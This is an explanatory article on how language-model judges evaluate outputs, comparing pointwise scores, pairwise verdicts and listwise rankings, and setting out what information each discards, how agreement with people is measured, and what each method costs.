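# Ranking several outputs or scoring each alone: judge models, Borda points and what each method discards

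## What a judge model is asked to do

A judge model is a language model that evaluates the outputs of other models. Developers use judge models to compare chatbots, to pick the best of several drafts and to supply the reward when they train a new model. A judge can read the outputs one at a time and score each on a fixed scale, or it can read several together and rank them. To turn a ranking into numbers, people usually use a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each output one point for every output ranked below it. Scores and rankings differ in cost, in the errors they are prone to and in what they record about the outputs.

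People use models as judges because much of what they ask a chatbot has no answer key. A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but it can't check a travel blog post. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice its common name, "LLM-as-a-judge". They argued that older automatic metrics also fail on open-ended questions, because they only measure how closely an output resembles a reference text. Human judgement remains the standard, but it is slow and expensive. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, paid annotators about $2,260 to score 640 long research reports. For a medical data set in the same benchmark, eight graduate students compared machine-written reviews on 30 topics, at a total cost of about 58,000 yuan.

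A judge prompt typically contains the user's original question, one or more candidates (the outputs under evaluation) and the criteria to apply. It may include a reference answer, and it must specify the form of the reply. Anyone can change the criteria by editing the prompt, but *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the verdict may also shift with the wording, the order of the candidates or randomness in the model's sampling. The main alternative to a prompted judge is a reward model, which developers train on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs to give the preferred one a higher score. Its criteria therefore come from the training data, and it usually gives no explanation.

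### Three requests for the same question

Suppose a user asks why leaves change colour in autumn, and four systems, A, B, C and D, answer. A judge model is usually asked to assess such answers in one of three ways, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) includes prompts for each. All the prompts tell the judge to be impartial and to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. They differ in how many answers the judge reads and what it must return.

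| Request | The judge reads | The judge returns | Example reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | the question and answer A | a whole number from 1 to 9 | 7 |
| Pairwise comparison | the question, A and B | the better answer, or a tie | A |
| Listwise ranking | the question, A, B, C and D | all four letters, best first | A, C, B, D |

Scoring all four answers pointwise takes three more calls to the judge. Suppose they return 5 for B, 7 for C and 2 for D, which ties C with A. A pairwise judge could also declare a tie between A and C if the prompt allows one. The listwise reply puts A above C, but Wang and colleagues' listwise prompt has the judge break ties at random, so a reader can't tell whether the judge rated A higher or placed it above C by chance.

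Sorting turns scores into a ranking, and some kind of vote or tournament turns a full set of pairwise verdicts into one, as *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) sets out. Nobody can recover the scores 7, 5, 7 and 2 from the ranking alone. Sorting the scores also doesn't always give the ranking that the judge would have returned if asked for one. Sun and colleagues tested several capable models and found an average agreement of 88.67% between rankings derived from scores and rankings requested directly. Weaker judges were less consistent.

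The number of candidates in the prompt and the form of the reply are separate choices. Wang and colleagues also had the judge score two answers within one prompt. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) has the judge give a preference between two answers and a number from 0 to 1 for its strength. Such hybrids recover some of the information that a ranking alone leaves out.

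### Order, margin and absolute level

A judgement can carry three kinds of information. Order is which candidate is better. Margin is how much better it is. Absolute level is how good a candidate is against a fixed standard, whatever its rivals happen to be. The distinction is easiest to see with three questions, each of which has three answers:

| Question | Scores for A, B, C | Ranking | Gap from A to B | Gap from B to C |
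|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9, 8, 7 | A, B, C | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 3, 2, 1 | A, B, C | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 9, 8, 1 | A, B, C | 1 | 7 |

All three questions produce the same ranking. The first two also have the same margins between answers, and differ only in that every answer to the first is good and every answer to the second is bad. On the third question, C is far behind. The ranking shows none of these differences, and a Borda count can't recover them because it uses only the ranking.

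A pairwise reply with grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" would separate the first question from the third, but not from the second. Reward models have a similar gap, even though they return one number per output, as a pointwise judge does. They are usually trained to minimise −log σ(R⁺ − R⁻), the objective Sun and colleagues give, where R⁺ is the reward for the preferred output, R⁻ is the reward for the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 5 to every reward does not change it, and nothing in the objective ties a reward of, say, 2 to any particular quality.

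None of this shows that scores are better. A judge that returns a 9 has stated a level, and the level may be wrong.

### Four uses of a judgement

How much the missing information matters depends on what the judgement is for.

The least demanding use of a judge model is to choose the best output for one prompt, as when a system drafts eight answers and shows the user one. A ranking is enough for this, and only first place matters. The judge still picks a draft if all eight are bad.

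Ranking systems over many prompts also requires combining the judgements. In the *Judge-Aware Ranking Framework*, judges compare two anonymous answers at a time, and a statistical model turns their verdicts into one strength score per system. The ranking is built from the order of the answers on each prompt, but the size of the differences between them may also matter. A system that wins narrowly on six prompts and fails badly on four looks good if one counts wins but may look bad if one averages scores.

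Testing an output against a pass mark requires an absolute score. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives the example of a system that monitors a patient's glucose and recommends actions. A safety check approves a recommendation only if its safety score is at least 0.7. A ranking would not be enough here, because the safest of five recommendations might still be dangerous. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) likewise links pointwise scoring to tasks that need calibrated absolute judgements, such as grading to a rubric and giving feedback to students.

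A pass mark also exposes errors that a ranking would hide. Chen and colleagues describe a 12,000-token answer to a chemistry question that covered a lot but barely addressed the user's problem. The judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it 9.26, while people gave it 5.87. For a technical survey that confused two similarly named features, the judge gave 8.85 and people gave 5.37. Both times, the judge's score was nearly 3.5 points too high. If it overscored every answer to a question by the same amount, its rankings would match people's rankings, but it would still pass work that people would fail.

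In the fourth use, the judgement becomes a reward in training. The developer's algorithm makes high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward ones less likely, so it needs a number for each output, or at least a preferred output and a rejected one. A pointwise score can be used directly, as it is in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*. Pairwise verdicts also work, and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists learning from AI feedback among their main applications. A ranking of several outputs must first be converted into points or pairs. Errors do more harm here than in the other uses because the model being trained learns from them.

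### Measuring agreement

Researchers test a judge model by comparing its judgements with human ratings or known answers. Three measures are common, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose people rank four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the judge scores them 8, 8, 5 and 6. The judge has tied A with B and put D above C.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs the judge gets right. Four answers make six pairs. The judge is right on four of them (A and B each beat C and D), wrong on one (C against D) and tied on one (A against B). Wang and colleagues give 1 point for the right winner, half a point for a tie and 0 for the wrong winner, which comes to 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75. Chen and colleagues give credit for a tie only where the reference also has a tie, so the same judge gets 4 out of 6, or 0.67.

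The choice of rule for ties affects how scoring compares with ranking. A judge that broke its ties by tossing a coin would earn half a point per tie on average, the same as it would get under half credit for leaving them tied. Under the stricter rule, it would do better by tossing the coin. The stricter rule therefore favours listwise ranking, which forces an order, over scores on a coarse scale, which often tie.

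Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks instead of scores. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Without ties it reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks and n is the number of candidates. Tied candidates share the average of their ranks, so the judge's ranks here are 1.5, 1.5, 4 and 3 against the reference's 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the full correlation formula gives ρ = 0.74. Because the differences are squared, one candidate far out of place costs more than several slightly out of place.

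Kendall's rank correlation, τ, goes back to counting pairs. It takes the pairs in the right order minus the pairs in the wrong order, and divides by the number of pairs. The variant τ-b adjusts the divisor for ties:

τ-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂)).

C and D are the counts of right and wrong pairs, T₁ counts pairs that only the judge ties, and T₂ counts pairs that only the reference ties. In the example, τ is (4 − 1) / √(6 × 5), or 0.55. With no ties on either side, τ is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 0.75 corresponds to a τ of 0.5, and random guessing gives a τ of 0 on average.

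A judge with higher accuracy can have a lower Spearman correlation. Chen and colleagues had models rank four surveys on each of 41 computer science topics. When the models judged structure with a rubric, Qwen3-Max had higher accuracy than Qwen3-32B without its thinking mode (0.80 against 0.60) but a lower Spearman correlation (0.67 against 0.76). This may be partly because of the strict rule on ties, and partly because the benchmark counts failed calls as wrong answers when it computes accuracy.

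All three measures depend only on the order of the scores when researchers compute them prompt by prompt. A judge that gives three outputs 9, 8 and 7 gets the same result as one that gives them 3, 2 and 1. Checking a pass mark requires a different measure, such as the share of pass or fail verdicts that match the known label.

Wang and colleagues measure how well a judge agrees with people on individual answers, and they point out that some benchmarks instead check whether the judge ranks whole models in the same order as people do. The second test is coarser. Random mistakes on single prompts tend to cancel out over hundreds of prompts, so a judge can rank the models well and still be a poor guide to any one answer.

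### Counting calls

With n candidates, pointwise scoring takes n calls. Comparing all pairs takes n(n − 1)/2 calls, and researchers usually double that by showing each pair in both orders to offset position bias (the effect of a candidate's place in the prompt on the verdict). A listwise ballot, which ranks all the candidates together, takes one call regardless of n.

| Request | Calls | Outputs read | With 8 candidates |
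|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | n | n | 8 calls, 8 outputs |
| All pairs, both orders | n(n − 1) | 2n(n − 1) | 56 calls, 112 outputs |
| One listwise ballot | 1 | n | 1 call, 8 outputs |

*SEAL* (2026) counts 28 pairwise calls for eight candidates because it shows each pair in only one order. It also notes that the single listwise call still uses a fair number of tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and providers charge for), since it includes all eight candidates.

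The saving is therefore smaller than the reduction in calls. *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025) compares the two methods on 15 candidates. Judging every pair in one order took 105 calls and 2,545 seconds, and cost $0.47. One listwise call took 98 seconds and cost $0.02, and its ranking was about as close to the reference, with a Spearman correlation of 0.864 against 0.854. The listwise method made 105 times fewer calls, but its bill was roughly 24 times smaller. That is still a large saving, though it comes from one small test.

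A ballot saves much less compared with pointwise scoring, because the judge reads each output once under either method and the ballot mainly avoids repeating the question and the instructions. Each additional ballot for the same prompt, for instance with the candidates in a different order, requires the judge to read all n outputs again. A ballot must also fit into one prompt. The four surveys that Chen and colleagues had their judges rank together total about 115,000 tokens per topic on average, and some calls in their benchmark failed because the prompt was too long for the model.

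## Scoring outputs one at a time

In pointwise scoring, an evaluator writes a rubric, chooses a scale and calls the judge once for each output. The evaluator then reads a score from each reply and averages each system's scores over all prompts.

The rubric lists the qualities that matter and, ideally, describes what different scores mean. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judge models score answers from 0 to 100 for correctness, instruction following, completeness, clarity and writing constraints, using a rubric that describes five bands of scores (0–20, 21–40 and so on). *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) uses a much shorter prompt, which names four qualities (helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness) and asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 with no explanation.

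Picking the best of several drafts also requires a rule for ties. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) breaks ties in favor of the draft that the model generated first.

### Choosing a scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six judge models score the same 150 items on three scales, 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, all allowing fractions. They measured agreement between the average human score and the average model score with an intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if one group consistently scores higher than the other. Agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100, so a finer scale did not always improve it. I would not conclude that 0–5 is generally best, since 0–10 did best on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions.

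The pooled figures also hide lower reliability on parts of the data. On the 0–5 scale, the reliability of the six models' average score was 0.944 over all items, close to the 0.957 for people. On MT-Bench alone, it was 0.632, against 0.899 for people.

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same outputs on 13 scales and converted the scores to a range of 0 to 100. On average, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from their value on the 0–5 scale. The share was 24% on an odd scale running from 0.74 to 1.48 and about 10% on the ordinary 0–10 scale. Some of this is probably variation between runs, because in a second experiment the share for the odd scale, averaged over six benchmarks, was 16%, compared with 23% in the first. Either way, comparing averages from different scales is unsafe.

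Judges also leave much of a scale unused. On a 1–100 scale, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly gave scores between 70 and 100 and favoured round numbers, according to *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024). In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 could use half points but gave each of 15 Thai bar-exam essays either 3.5 or 7.5. Its written justifications were coherent, so the problem seems to lie in how it turned an assessment into a number. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which scores bunch in the middle of the scale instead. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges tend to give particular scores, and that reordering the rubric's options did little to change this.

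### The most likely score or the mean

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The usual way to get a score is to take the most likely token, say "7", and ignore the rest. The alternative is to read the probabilities of all the score tokens, rescale them to sum to 1, and take the weighted mean:

mean score = Σ k · p(k),

where p(k) is the probability of score k. Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities to three answers:

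| Answer | p(5) | p(6) | p(7) | p(8) | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 7 | 7.3 |
| B | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 7 | 6.8 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 | 8 | 6.5 |

A and B tie on the most likely score, but their means differ because the judge puts more of the remaining probability on 8 for A and on 6 for B. C has the highest most likely score but the lowest mean, because the judge gives it a 60% chance of a 5 or a 6. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that, in general, taking the most likely score maps many different distributions to the same number.

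A yes/no verdict also loses information if the evaluator keeps only the likelier answer, since probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 for "yes" would both become "yes". The evaluator can instead use the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", as *Auditing the Judge* (2026) does.

Wang and colleagues found that the mean was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. For pointwise scoring, they attributed the gap mainly to ties. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found that scores based on the whole distribution usually did better.

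Calculating the mean requires the token probabilities, which not every provider gives in full. *Auditing the Judge* mentions a commercial service that returns only the 20 most likely tokens. Twenty tokens are enough for a nine-point scale but could cut off part of the distribution on a 100-point one.

Taking the mean of the judge's score distribution also helps less if the judge writes an explanation first, because the explanation largely determines the score. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a brief explanation before the score, the average standard deviation of its score distribution on one benchmark fell from 0.103 to 0.039, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

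### What separate scores keep and lose

A pointwise score records an output's absolute quality, though not always accurately. In *RealMath-Eval*, four judge models marked 224 high-school maths answers. The best model matched the expert's mark on 37.9% of them and was off by two or more marks on 26.3%. When a second person re-marked 50 of the answers, the two markers agreed exactly on 82% and were never two marks apart.

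Scores also preserve some information about how much better one output is than another, though the steps on the scale may not represent equal differences in quality. A developer who has compared four systems can add a fifth by scoring only its outputs and comparing its average with the others, provided the judge, prompt and scale are the same.

A judge that scores outputs one at a time can't compare them. If two answers give different dates for the same treaty, each may look plausible alone, but reading them together shows that at least one is wrong.

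A judge may not apply the same standard from one call to the next, either. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) describes a test in which a system transcribed 39 tables, producing eight successive versions of each. A judge scored every version three times with identical inputs. All three scores agreed in 68.6% of cases, but the top-scoring version, or set of tied versions, was the same all three times for only 41% of the tables. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports worse repeatability on MT-Bench, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance, and 0.8 is the usual threshold for good agreement. Across three runs, alpha was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 and 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1.

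Averaging over many prompts removes most of this random variation, but not a judge's bias toward a particular system. Suppose a judge passes 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. A system with 60% good answers then has a pass rate of 60%, and a system with 50% good answers has a pass rate of 55%, so the order is right even though the judge is often wrong. If the second system's bad answers are unusually fluent and the judge passes half of them, its pass rate rises to 65% and it ranks above the better system.

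In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied when a judge's scores are enough to rank systems without true labels. They proved that with two score levels and unlimited data, a judge always ranks systems correctly if it does better than chance and makes the same kinds of errors on every system. This does not hold in general with three or more levels. To see why, suppose a judge gives system X a score of 1 on 90% of prompts and 3 on 10%, and gives system Y a score of 1 on 60% and 3 on 40%. If the judge is perfect, Y is better, with an average of 1.8 against 1.2.

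But the judge might score true 1s and 3s correctly and give a true 2 a score of 1 nine times out of ten and 3 otherwise. Then X's answers could all be 2s, for a true average of 2.0, and X would be better than Y, whose true average is still 1.8. The scores are identical in both cases, so more data of the same kind can't show which case is true, but some human labels could.

### Picking the best output for one prompt

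A judge can look very good by the usual measure and still be useless for choosing between outputs for the same prompt. Take two prompts with two outputs each:

| Prompt | Output | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 8 | 8 |
| First | B | 9 | 8 |
| Second | C | 2 | 2 |
| Second | D | 3 | 2 |

The correlation between the two columns is 36/√(37 × 36), or about 0.99, yet the judge's scores don't distinguish A from B, or C from D. All of the agreement comes from the judge scoring the better outputs for the first prompt above those for the second, which doesn't help anyone choose between answers to the first prompt.

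The within-prompt correlation removes this effect by subtracting each prompt's average from the judge's scores and from the true qualities before correlating them. In the example, all the judge's scores become 0, so the correlation is undefined.

Landesberg measured how much this matters in practice, mainly on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers. Three came from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one of them with a different system prompt, and the fourth came from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. The reference was a quality score between 0 and 1 that came with the data. Landesberg takes this score as given but acknowledges that it is only a proxy for true quality.

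GPT-5's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values, and it gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs from the same prompt.

Landesberg's main measure of usefulness is the share of the possible gain that the judge captures:

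share captured = (Q_judge − Q_random) / (Q_best − Q_random).

The Q values are the average reference quality of the answers chosen by the judge, chosen at random, and chosen by always taking the best answer. GPT-5 captured 21.0%. It picked the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

The pattern was similar for five other judges, each tested on up to 500 of the prompts:

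| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

The within-prompt correlation was lower every time, but the best judge still captured more than two thirds of the gain. Pointwise scoring can evidently do better than the 21% in the main study.

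The choice of test outputs also affects how well a judge appears to perform. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt in the main data set, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the gain it captured rose to 67.2%. Both rose because the bad answers were easy to spot, while the judge was no better at telling the similar answers apart.

#### What pairwise judging recovered

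Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare answers directly, on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the gain captured rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The pairs include 500 with an obviously unhelpful answer, which makes both methods look better. In 3,662 pairs, the pointwise scores tied although the reference preferred one answer. The pairwise judge chose a winner in nearly all of these and was right 78.5% of the time, so the model could detect differences that the tied scores had hidden.

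It is less clear that pairwise judging helps to choose among four answers. On 3,741 prompts, adding up the available pairwise wins captured 51.3% of the gain, compared with 20.7% for separate scores. However, almost none of these prompts had verdicts for all six pairs. In two smaller tests that did compare every pair, pairwise judging did worse than pointwise scoring:

| Judge | Prompts | Gain captured by scores | Gain captured by all six pairs |
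|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

These results are hard to reconcile with the others. GPT-5's pointwise scores captured 79.8% of the gain here but 21.0% in the main study, which suggests that the small samples are unrepresentative or that the two set-ups differ in an important way. I trust the result for two answers but consider the question still open for four answers.

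### How many score levels an order needs

A judge with k score levels can sort outputs into at most k groups, so ranking n outputs without ties requires at least n levels. Even with n levels, two neighbouring outputs tie if no boundary between levels falls between them.

In *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025) calculated how many raters are needed to rank items scored one at a time when nobody knows where the boundaries between ratings are. In their model, all raters agree on the true order and make no mistakes. Each rater says yes to every item above a personal cut-off, so a rater can separate two items only if the cut-off lies between them. They proved that a near-perfect order of n items takes on the order of n² raters, whereas sorting by direct comparison takes on the order of n log n comparisons.

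If the cut-offs are distributed like the items' qualities and the number of raters, m, is much larger than the number of items, n, the largest possible error is about 2n²/m places in total. For 100 items and 10,000 yes/no raters, that is about two places. A rater with k levels has k − 1 cut-offs and, if they fall at random, is equivalent to k − 1 yes/no raters, so about 101 raters with 100 levels each would do as well.

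In Landesberg's study, which used four answers per prompt and 20 score values, 67% of pairs tied. Only 5% would have tied if the judge had used all 20 values equally often and independently of the prompt. The rate was higher because answers to the same prompt are usually close in quality, and a judge tends to give close answers the same round number.

Landesberg also simulated judges with the same amount of noise but different numbers of levels. Continuous scores captured 57.6% of the gain, 20 levels captured 54.9%, and five levels captured 40.8%. Landesberg concludes that 20 levels is a meaningful bottleneck. I read the simulation differently, because a loss of less than three percentage points is small next to the difference between 21% and 61%. How the judge uses the levels probably matters more than how many there are.

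### Finer scales, repeated calls and added rankings

A finer scale may not prevent ties, because a judge may use only part of it. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 could choose from 101 whole numbers but used about 20. Wang and colleagues found that going from 9 levels to 99 greatly reduced ties for the rounded mean but not for GPT-4o's most likely score. An evaluator who wants finer scores should therefore combine a finer scale with the mean of the score distribution.

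Rescaling the scores afterwards can correct a judge that is too generous, but if higher scores always map to higher scores, it doesn't change the order or break ties. When Landesberg applied such corrections to five judges, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but the gain captured hardly changed.

Averaging the scores from repeated calls can break ties if the judge's sampling is random. An output just below the boundary between 7 and 8 will sometimes get an 8, and the average reflects how often. It approximates the mean score that could be calculated directly if the provider revealed the probabilities. Breaking a tie helps only if the difference between the averages reflects a difference in quality. On 500 prompts, Landesberg found that the top score was tied 99% of the time with one call per answer and 29% of the time with the average of five, while accuracy rose only from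 48.4% to 51.4%.

Making five calls per answer also costs five times as much as making one. Landesberg simulated a cheaper scheme that scores every answer once, then makes further calls for the top two only if their scores are close. It reached 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

Averaging repeated calls to a judge reduces random noise but does not correct a consistent bias. If each score is the true quality plus a fixed bias and independent random noise with standard deviation σ, averaging m scores reduces the noise to σ/√m. With a bias of 5 points and noise of 6, averaging five calls reduces the noise to 2.7, but the expected score is still 5 points too high. A bias that is larger for one kind of output, such as long answers, can also change how the outputs rank.

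*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that each judge scored essays fairly consistently but erred in its own direction, so "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Consistent scores are therefore poor evidence of accuracy. Setting the sampling temperature to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats, but shifted each judge's average severity by no more than 9 points on a 1,000-point scale.

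Another remedy is to collect a ranking alongside the scores. *Integrating Rankings into Quantized Scores in Peer Review* (2022) tests this on 426 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Reducing the reviewers' ten-point scores to five levels left 32.2% ties. Using each reviewer's ranking to adjust the scores cut ties to 8.0% when each reviewer had six papers, but only to 23.2% when each had two, since a ranking of two papers adds only one comparison.

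## Ranking several outputs in one prompt

In listwise ranking, the judge can compare all the candidates directly, but it returns only their order.

### Running a ballot

The evaluator first removes anything that shows which system wrote an output, such as a sentence in which a chatbot gives its name. The evaluator then shuffles the outputs, labels them A, B, C and so on, and records which system each label stands for. The labels should change from prompt to prompt. If one system were always A, a judge that tends to prefer the first answer would consistently favour that system.

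The prompt then states the criteria and the format of the reply. In a prompt for ranking seven answers, Wang and colleagues tell the judge to ignore the answers' order, their length and the assistants' names. The judge must list the seven letters, best first, inside double square brackets, so that a program can easily find the list.

The program should check that every label appears exactly once. With four answers, "A, C, B, D" passes. "A, C, B" omits D, and "A, C, C, D" repeats C and omits B. The check only tests the form of the reply, so a judge that returned "A, B, C, D" for every prompt would always pass.

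Small judge models often fail to give a usable reply, even to a simple ranking prompt. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* tested 13 models with at most 8 billion parameters. Its listwise prompt asked for just the number of the best of four answers, which is easier than ranking all four, but only 69.1% of replies were usable, compared with 78.6% when the models scored each answer separately. The listwise rate ranged from 43.5% for the Qwen3 family to 99.2% for Mistral.

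The rule for unusable replies can change the result. Wang and colleagues treat a ranking they can't read as a tie. *Small Reward Models* counts it as an error, because a program that relies on the judge would get no signal from an unreadable ranking. Under that rule, the listwise judges picked the best of four answers 21.0% of the time, which is worse than guessing. On usable replies alone, the figure was 34.3%, although the prompts that produced usable replies were probably easier.

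The evaluator can also repeat the call with the answers reshuffled, which makes sense if the judge left out a label. But many of the unusable replies in that test were ties or statements that the judge didn't know enough to decide. Repeating the call until the judge gives a strict order would replace those replies with an arbitrary ranking. A reasonable compromise is to retry once, then exclude the ballot if the reply is still unusable and report how many were excluded. Putting a missing label in last place is worse, since it penalises a system for the judge's mistake.

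### Three prompt designs

Suppose a judge considers A and C equally good, B worse and D worst. Its reply depends on what the prompt asks for:

| Design | Reply |
|---|---|
| List only | A, C, B, D |
| All pairs first, then a list | A beats B, A ties C, A beats D, C beats B, B beats D, C beats D; then A, C, B, D |
| Tiers | A and C; then B; then D |

Asking for only the ranked list gets the shortest reply, but if the prompt forbids ties, the reply doesn't show that A and C were equal.

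Wang and colleagues tested a version of the pairs-first design in which the prompt lists all 21 pairs of seven answers in random order. For each pair, the judge writes the letter of the better answer or an equals sign, then ranks all seven answers in the same reply, breaking ties at random. The pairwise verdicts therefore preserve ties that the final list loses, and they can also reveal contradictions. They don't necessarily improve the list, since asking for it directly was more accurate on all three data sets in the study.

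A tier prompt lets the judge rank several outputs as equal. The validity check is still that each label appears once, in any tier. Four outputs have 24 possible strict orders but 75 possible tier lists, so a tier list can carry more information. Tiers also have theoretical support, since *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) defines a rational judge as one whose preferences form an order that allows ties.

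It is less clear whether judges use tiers well, and direct evidence seems scarce. A judge could avoid hard decisions by putting nearly every output in one tier. In pairwise comparisons, Wang and colleagues got slightly better results overall from prompts that forbade ties.

Tiers can also record absolute quality if the prompt defines what each tier means. If the top tier means "correct and complete" and the bottom tier means "wrong", the judge can put all four answers in the bottom tier. This amounts to giving each answer a coarse score after reading them together. Without such definitions, tiers record only order and ties.

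### Strength of preference from token probabilities

A list contains no margins, but the probabilities behind it show how close each choice was. When the judge writes the first letter, it assigns a probability to every label. It does so again for second place, and so on. Suppose a judge writes A, C, B, D with these probabilities:

| Place | p(A) | p(B) | p(C) | p(D) | Judge writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
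| 1 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.02 | A |
| 2 | – | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | C |
| 3 | – | 0.90 | – | 0.10 | B |
| 4 | – | – | – | 1.00 | D |

To compare outputs i and j, Wang and colleagues calculate

p_r(i) / (p_r(i) + p_r(j))

at each place r, where p_r(i) is the probability of writing i there. They average the results from first place down to the place where the judge writes i or j. A result of 0.5 means no preference, and 1 means certainty that i is better.

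A and C appear together only in the first row, because the judge writes A there. The strength of A over C is 0.50/0.90, or 0.56. For C over B, the first two rows give 0.83 and 0.74, which average 0.79. For B over D, the first three rows give 0.80, 0.83 and 0.90, which average 0.84. The choice between A and C was therefore nearly even, while the other two preferences were fairly strong.

The averages can contradict the list. If B is far ahead of C in the first row but C is slightly ahead in the second, the judge lists C before B even though B has the better average.

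On MT-Bench, using these strengths with the list-only prompt barely changed GPT-4o's accuracy (85.9%, against 86.8% for the written list). But it reduced the mean squared error from 0.168 to 0.133, measured against the share of people who preferred each answer. The strengths were therefore a better guide to which preferences were doubtful.

These figures measure the judge's confidence, not the size of the difference in quality. A judge could be 99% sure that one of two nearly identical answers is better because the other has a typo. Like the mean score, the method requires token probabilities.

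### What a joint ranking gains and loses

A single call applies one standard to all the outputs. Suppose A deserves a 7 and B a 6, but a judge scoring them separately rates A a point too low and B a point too high. The scores are then 6 and 7, which reverses the correct order. If the judge reads both answers in one call and is equally strict with both, the order is right. It can also detect contradictions between the answers, and it reads the question and instructions only once.

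The shared standard applies only within the call, however, and the ranking still leaves out absolute level. Suppose an evaluator tests four systems, improves them all and tests them again. The true quality of each system, out of 10, is as follows:

| System | Quality, round 1 | Rank, round 1 | Quality, round 2 | Rank, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
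| D | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the pass mark is 5, every system fails in round 1, yet A still comes first. In round 2, three of the four pass. The rankings show only that A and B swapped places. A looks worse although it improved by 2 points, and D's improvement from 1 to 4 doesn't show up.

The ranks of four systems add up to 10 on every ballot, so the average rank is always 2.5 however many prompts are used, and one system can rise only if another falls. To measure progress, the evaluator needs a fixed reference, such as pointwise scores from the same judge and prompt, outputs from round 1 in the round 2 ballots, or an anchor of known quality.

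### Cycles

A judge is transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. If it prefers C to A instead, the three preferences form a cycle, and no ranking can satisfy all of them. *TrustJudge* also counts a judge as inconsistent if it ties A with B and B with C but not A with C. This second kind is easier to excuse, because a judge that can't detect a half-point difference may still detect a full point.

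Cycles can arise even if every single comparison is sensible. Suppose a judge prefers whichever answer is better on at least two of three criteria:

| Answer | Accuracy | Depth | Clarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

A beats B on accuracy and depth, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on depth and clarity. The totals are equal, so this cycle hides what is arguably a tie.

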